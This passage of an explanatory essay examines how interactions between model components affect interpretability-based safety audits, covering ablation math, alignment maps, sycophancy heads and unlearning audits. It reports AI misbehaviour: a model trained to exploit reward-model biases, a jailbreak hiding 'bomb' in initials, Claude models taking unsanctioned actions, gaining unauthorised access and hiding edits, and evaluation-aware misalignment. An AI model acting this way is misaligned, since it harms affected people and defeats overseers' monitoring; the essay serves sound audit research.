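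The copying circuits might have this structure, with alternative branches around a shared core, like B and C around A. Corrupting all the edges of one circuit reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, so the rest of the model did not contain a complete second route. But Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show that the model itself has redundant pathways, and that researchers would have to ablate several circuits to find out.

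### Changing the replacement values

The list is unique only for a given choice of replacement values. Suppose a network multiplies two activations, $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, so the clean output is 6.

| Replacement values for $x$ and $y$ | $v(x)$ | $v(y)$ | $v(xy)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 and 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

For replacement values $x_0$ and $y_0$, the interaction is $-(x - x_0)(y - y_0)$. The same multiplication on the same input can therefore look like an AND gate or an OR gate, or show no interaction if a replacement equals the original value.

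The scores for single components also change with the replacement values, so ordinary circuit graphs have this problem too, but higher-order models have more numbers that depend on those values. A claim that two components back each other up applies only to the replacement values used in the experiment.

### Rotating the components

A change of components can remove the interaction altogether. Instead of $x$ and $y$, we can describe the same state by

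$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. The product becomes a difference of squares:

$$xy = \frac{u^2 - w^2}{2}.$$

The output is now one function of $u$ plus another function of $w$, so the interaction is zero for any replacement values. With replacement values of zero, ablating $u$ does 6.25 units of damage, ablating $w$ does −0.25, and ablating both does 6, which is the sum. Conversely, a network that subtracts the squares of two neurons has no interaction between those neurons, but a researcher who studies rotated directions will find one.

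For any function made up of squares and products of pairs, some rotation removes all the interactions. No rotation can do this for a three-way product, but a larger set of features can:

$$24\,xyz = (x+y+z)^3 - (x+y-z)^3 - (x-y+z)^3 - (-x+y+z)^3.$$

If each sum in parentheses is a feature, the output is additive in four features, although the state has only three dimensions. Learned dictionaries often have more features than dimensions, so whether a joint effect appears can depend on which features the dictionary contains.

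The architecture makes some choices of unit more natural than others. An MLP layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons a natural unit, but the residual stream has no comparably obvious axes. Different natural units can still lead to different conclusions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one input to another.

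Interventions may not pick out a single model. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable of the simpler model.

### Factorising the activations

Some higher-order models describe which activations occur together. A factor graph might write the joint probability of three activations as

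$$p(a,b,c) = \phi_1(a,b)\,\phi_2(b,c).$$

These factors aren't unique. Multiplying $\phi_1$ by any positive function of $b$ and dividing $\phi_2$ by the same function leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single three-way factor could also replace both.

Researchers can make the terms unique by choosing a reference state and applying the interaction formula to the logarithm of the probability. The reference state, like a redundancy measure, is a convention that the data don't determine. The method also requires every combination of values to have a positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

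The Hammersley–Clifford theorem also requires every combination of values to be possible. Suppose a graph joins two variables whenever they are dependent given all the others. Under that condition, the theorem guarantees that the joint distribution is a product of factors, each covering a group of variables that are all joined to one another. Researchers could then use patterns of dependence to identify which factors they need.

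Neural networks generally violate this condition, because each activation is an exact function of the input and most combinations of activations never occur. Suppose A, B and C always carry the same random bit. Once we know C, we learn nothing more about A from B, and the same holds for the other pairs. The rule therefore gives no edges, which would mean the bits are independent, although they are always equal. Several causal graphs fit these bits, but only an intervention can distinguish them, as with the exclusive or of two coins.

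### Mappings that can fit anything

Rotations are a narrow class of changes, and researchers sometimes allow more flexible ones when they match a network to an algorithm. They use an alignment map to translate a layer's activations into new variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They then replace one of these variables with its value from another input, translate back to activations, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

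Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any one-to-one function, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The main further assumptions are that different inputs give different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then work out the algorithm's variables from the input and choose activations that produce the required output, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

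Sutter and colleagues trained maps to match an algorithm for the indirect object identification (IOI) task to Pythia models. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it perfectly even to untrained models with random weights. When the maps were limited to rotations, the quality of the match followed the model's actual performance more closely.

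Testing on new data helps expose such maps, but an ordinary held-out test isn't always enough. The flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names had not appeared in training.

Limiting the map to linear functions is a common safeguard, though its justification is uncertain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They used one to make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia-1b used a singular or plural verb, although English verbs don't agree with gender. The map combined a direction that distinguishes gender with an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Swapping the combined variable between a sentence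 about a man and one about a woman therefore moved the model towards a plural verb.

The same problem affected a more plausible claim about addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, a variable found using a linear map seemed to control whether the model carried a 1. Removing the two associated directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model's accuracy hardly depended on them, although other components might have compensated.

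With a flexible map, we can hide interactions as well as invent variables. In the multiplication example, if $y$ isn't zero, we can replace $x$ and $y$ with $u = xy$ and $w = y$. We can still recover $x$ as $u/w$, and the output is just $u$, with no interaction. But $u$ is already the answer, so this description doesn't explain the multiplication.

Even with fixed components, a higher-order model can have enough terms to fit any set of measurements, so a perfect fit from such a model isn't evidence for a mechanism. For twelve components, a full list of interactions can reproduce all 4,096 measurements exactly, including the noise. A model with only a few interactions can fail to match the measurements, so researchers who fix the components and replacement values in advance can test it on new combinations of ablations, as Erramilli does.

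## Whether safety audits would reach different conclusions

Researchers do not appear to have published a case in which rerunning a safety audit with a higher-order model reversed its conclusion. Joint effects could still make some audit claims wrong, especially the claim that a component doesn't matter because removing it alone had no effect. Other claims would hold regardless of the interactions.

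### What auditors have learned from circuits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to the model's training data, one bias was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. The model often added such rhymes, although nobody had directly trained it to.

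Lindsey and colleagues found six features linked to these biases. The clearest one was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversation format. Inhibiting the bias features together lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, it lowered the share of answers that told the user to call 9-1-1 from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote from 56% to 0%. Inhibiting a feature here meant setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, so just removing the features might have had a smaller effect.

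Other findings in the same work, all about Claude 3.5 Haiku, have different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Finding | Evidence | Components changed together? |
|---|---|---|
| The model made up a cosine without calculating it | No calculation visible in the graph | No intervention |
| The model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested | Inhibiting each cluster of features; changing the suggestion | Within each cluster |
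| Features for the start of a sentence help to trigger a late refusal | Setting the features to zero | Yes |

The late refusal shows how a circuit graph can mislead an auditor. A user had hidden the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence with "However". When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention patterns, as a circuit graph does, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they let the attention patterns respond, it went on complying. Asking the model not to use punctuation also made the trick somewhat more effective. An auditor who trusted the frozen version would have drawn the opposite conclusion about how these features affect safety. Correcting that error didn't require a higher-order model, because the researchers only had to change the same features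 and let the rest of the network react.

AI companies report similar experiments in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, subtracting one of these representations from the model's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the methods it tried out in its alignment assessment.

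For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for internal representations behind destructive actions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which the model gave itself permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to, then hid what it had done. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. This evidence comes from reading activations, so it doesn't show that the features caused the behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, says the researchers also used gradients to find causally important features. Gradients can miss features that, like backup heads, matter only when others are missing.

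Outside assessments can rely on behaviour alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) follows up a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. An account of the model's internal interactions might change the explanation for these actions, but it could not change the count, which is based on what the model did.

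### Four kinds of claim

Interactions threaten some claims about components and leave others untouched.

| Claim | Interactions that could overturn it | Interactions that could not |
|---|---|---|
| A feature causes an output | None, if changing the feature changed the output | All |
| A component plays no part | Any that include the component | Those among other components |
| Removing a set removes a behaviour | Those within the set, if the auditor added up separate effects | Those within the set, if the auditor removed it all at once |
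| A finding holds on other prompts | Those with components whose activity differs between prompts | Those with components whose activity stays the same |

Suppose features A and B must both be active for a model to refuse a request. Removing either one lowers a refusal score from 10 to 0, and so does removing both. The joint drop is therefore 10 points smaller than the sum of the separate drops, an interaction of −10. An auditor who tests only A would correctly conclude that A causes the refusal on this prompt, and learning about B wouldn't change that. The auditor would be wrong only in claiming that A supplies all 10 points by itself.

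A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that features for detecting harm and for refusing combined to make Claude 3.5 Haiku choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering one refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, which is a causal effect of that feature regardless of how many other features are involved.

Claims that a component has no effect are much less secure. For example, a model might have two ways of recognising a test, A and B, either of which is enough to keep it well behaved. It never misbehaves when intact or when only one of them is removed, but it misbehaves in 20% of runs when both are. An auditor who removed A and B separately would report that neither affects the model's behaviour, but the interaction of +20 percentage points shows that both do. A negative interaction can also refute a claim of no effect. If removing B alone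 led to misbehaviour in 20% of runs, and removing A as well reduced this to 5%, then A would matter even though removing it from the intact model changed nothing.

The claim that component A plays no part is true only if every interaction that includes A is zero. A network with 30 components has about 537 million of these, counting A's own effect, and ablating A alone measures one of them. The intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect, so that result isn't a claim of absence, but 8% could be too low if the model had other ways of recognising a test. Claims based on a graph with no intervention are weaker still. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Haiku may have done some calculation of the cosine that their method couldn't detect.

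An auditor's conclusion about removing a set of features depends on whether the features were tested together or one at a time. Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 10, and removing any one of three features lowers it by 3. An auditor who adds these effects would predict that removing all three leaves a strength of 1. But if each pair has an interaction of −1.5 and there is no three-way interaction, removing all three lowers the strength by only 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which leaves 5.5. If the pairwise interactions were positive instead, removing all three would lower the strength by more than 9.

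If the auditor had removed the three features together, the measurement would include these interactions and any repair by the rest of the network, because backup components respond during the same run. The results for the hidden-goal model have this advantage. Their main weakness is the small sample. Lindsey and colleagues drew 50 answers to the law-school question and none mentioned voting, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

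A removal that works on the test prompts may still fail on others. Suppose a behaviour needs either A or B, and B is inactive on all the test prompts. Removing A stops the behaviour in every test, but not in later conversations where B is active. If B is inactive in those conversations too, its interaction with A does no harm. An auditor likewise needs to know which of the interchangeable neurons and alternative circuits found in other experiments are active on the prompts that matter.

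The hidden-goal model also tended to recommend chocolate in recipes, but the bias features contributed only weakly to this behavior. Features for ordinary cooking contributed more, apparently because training had rewarded the behavior directly. A finding about the rhymes therefore didn't fully apply to the recipes. Lindsey and colleagues could see this in an ordinary attribution graph because the additional routes appeared as separate edges.

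### Removing six heads and ten heads

Jain and colleagues' study of sycophancy came closer to a direct test. They used 948 descriptions of social pressure and instructed Gemma-2-9B to play people who agree for three reasons: to be warm, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They then ablated 96 attention heads one at a time. For 26 heads, ablation disrupted the warm mode over 1.5 times as much as the others. They found no heads specific to either of the other modes, and suggest that interventions on particular heads may work for the warm mode while the others may need broader changes.

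That suggestion relies partly on single ablations having found no heads specific to approval-seeking. If two such heads could replace each other, neither would stand out when ablated alone. Jain and colleagues ablated some heads together, but only ones that had already scored highly. The table gives the change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) from ablating heads together, divided by the sum of the changes from ablating them separately.

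| Reason for agreeing | Six heads | Ten heads | Ten heads, as a share of the layer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.18 | 0.96 | 4.4% |
| Approval | 0.17 | 1.48 | 1.6% |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.24 | 1.27 | 1.7% |

An auditor who stopped at six heads would be misled about the effect of removing a few more. For approval-seeking, removing six heads together produced a change of 0.002, while removing ten produced a change of 0.052, about 22 times as much. The sum of the changes from removing each head separately grew only 2.5 times. That sum would have predicted too large a change for six heads and too small a change for ten.

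Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for one another, but a low ratio is no better evidence of compensation here than it was for pairs. If the logit changes are small and additive, the ratio can be from 0 to 6 for six heads and from 0 to 10 for ten. All the measured ratios are within these ranges. Recording the logits for each ablation would show whether any interaction remains.

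The metric also covers the whole next-token prediction, so it doesn't measure whether the answers became less sycophantic. The broader conclusion, that no small group of heads carries most of the computation, is better supported because it comes from a joint ablation, in which the ten heads together accounted for less than 5% of the full layer's effect.

An auditor's conclusion can also depend on whether the test adds or removes activation directions. For approval-seeking, adding eight directions to a neutral run at layer 18 reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour. Removing 32 such directions from an approval-seeking run at the same layer had less than 1% of the effect of zeroing the layer. An auditor who tried only the addition might conclude that these directions control the behaviour, while one who tried only the removal might conclude that they hardly matter. This resembles an OR gate,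 in which an input can be sufficient without being necessary. However, the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because zeroing a whole layer disrupts much more than approval-seeking.

### Auditing what a model has forgotten

Companies may have to make a model forget private or copyrighted data, and an audit must then establish that the data no longer influences the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies partial information decomposition (PID) to this problem. The two sources are the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same text, and the target is whether that text belongs to the data to be forgotten. The paper uses "residual knowledge" for the redundant information, which both models carry, and "unlearned knowledge" for information that only the original carries.

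To estimate the redundancy, they trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on each model's activations and required the two probes to make the same predictions. They compared the results with Forget Quality, a standard measure of how closely the model's outputs match those of a model that never trained on the data. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of invented author profiles.

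| Unlearning method | Forget Quality | Residual (bits) | Unlearned (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | 0.002 | Not reported |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the data, left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, while retraining left almost none. Goel and colleagues argue that Forget Quality hides this leak, but gradient ascent also ranks last on Forget Quality, and on Llama the two measures put the five methods in almost the same order. They disagree more on Gemma, where RMU, which edits internal representations, had a Forget Quality of only 0.56 but the lowest residual knowledge, at 0.07 bits. NPO and SimNPO both scored 0.73 on Forget Quality but left 0.23 and 0.13 bits.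 An auditor choosing a method for Gemma could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which measure they used.

Residual knowledge also predicted which models were vulnerable to attack. One attack restores forgotten material by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless examples. On Llama, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with this attack's success, compared with 0.41 for a test used to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a text.

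The estimates are inconsistent, though. By the PID equations, residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, it is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. The contrast between gradient ascent and retraining is larger than this discrepancy, but the smaller differences between methods may not be reliable.

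PID wasn't necessary to find the leak either. Goel and colleagues had already found it with an ordinary probe on the unlearned models, and their comparison of attack predictors doesn't include that probe. They don't use PID's synergy term, and the two sources in their decomposition are whole models, not components within one. Their work shows that looking inside a model can reverse a conclusion based on its outputs, but it doesn't show that interactions between components can reverse one.

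Goel and colleagues' method can also miss joint effects. Its probes are logistic regressions, which add up evidence from separate activations. If a model stored the answer as the exclusive or of two activations, a probe could fail to detect any information in them. Goel and colleagues treat their estimate of redundancy as a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low value is weaker evidence that it succeeded.

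### How far audits depend on mechanisms

Better circuit models would not affect many audits because the audits' errors come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic discovered after assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. The first search was incomplete because of where Anthropic had looked, so knowing how the model's components interact wouldn't have helped.

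A simple intervention can also be enough to change an audit's conclusion. Researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score by subtracting a single direction, without using a circuit graph or list of interactions. A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) found that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change a model's behaviour. These ordinary connections can therefore help auditors decide what to test.

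Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from pursuing complete mechanistic accounts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

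The reasons for Anthropic's change make internal evidence more important, even if circuits become less so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read that reasoning may miss more. This increases the need for monitors that read activations. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active. A monitor that checks features one at a time can miss a warning sign that appears only in combination. Developers can train a classifier on many features at once to catch these signs, without working out how the features produce the behaviour.

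Mechanisms matter more when an audit has to rule something out. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding no problem with their methods would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because they might well have missed one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and uses a method that detects 30% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Finding nothing lowers the chance of danger only to 7.2%. With a method that detects 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. Joint tests would help such an audit to the extent that they raise the detection rate.

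Researchers could begin to measure this on the hidden-goal model, because they already know what an audit should find. Its six bias features have only 64 subsets, so researchers could inhibit every subset on each prompt and check whether any feature seems irrelevant alone but matters in combination. They could then keep all six inhibited and test other features one at a time to look for what still produces the rhyme in the remaining 12% of cases.
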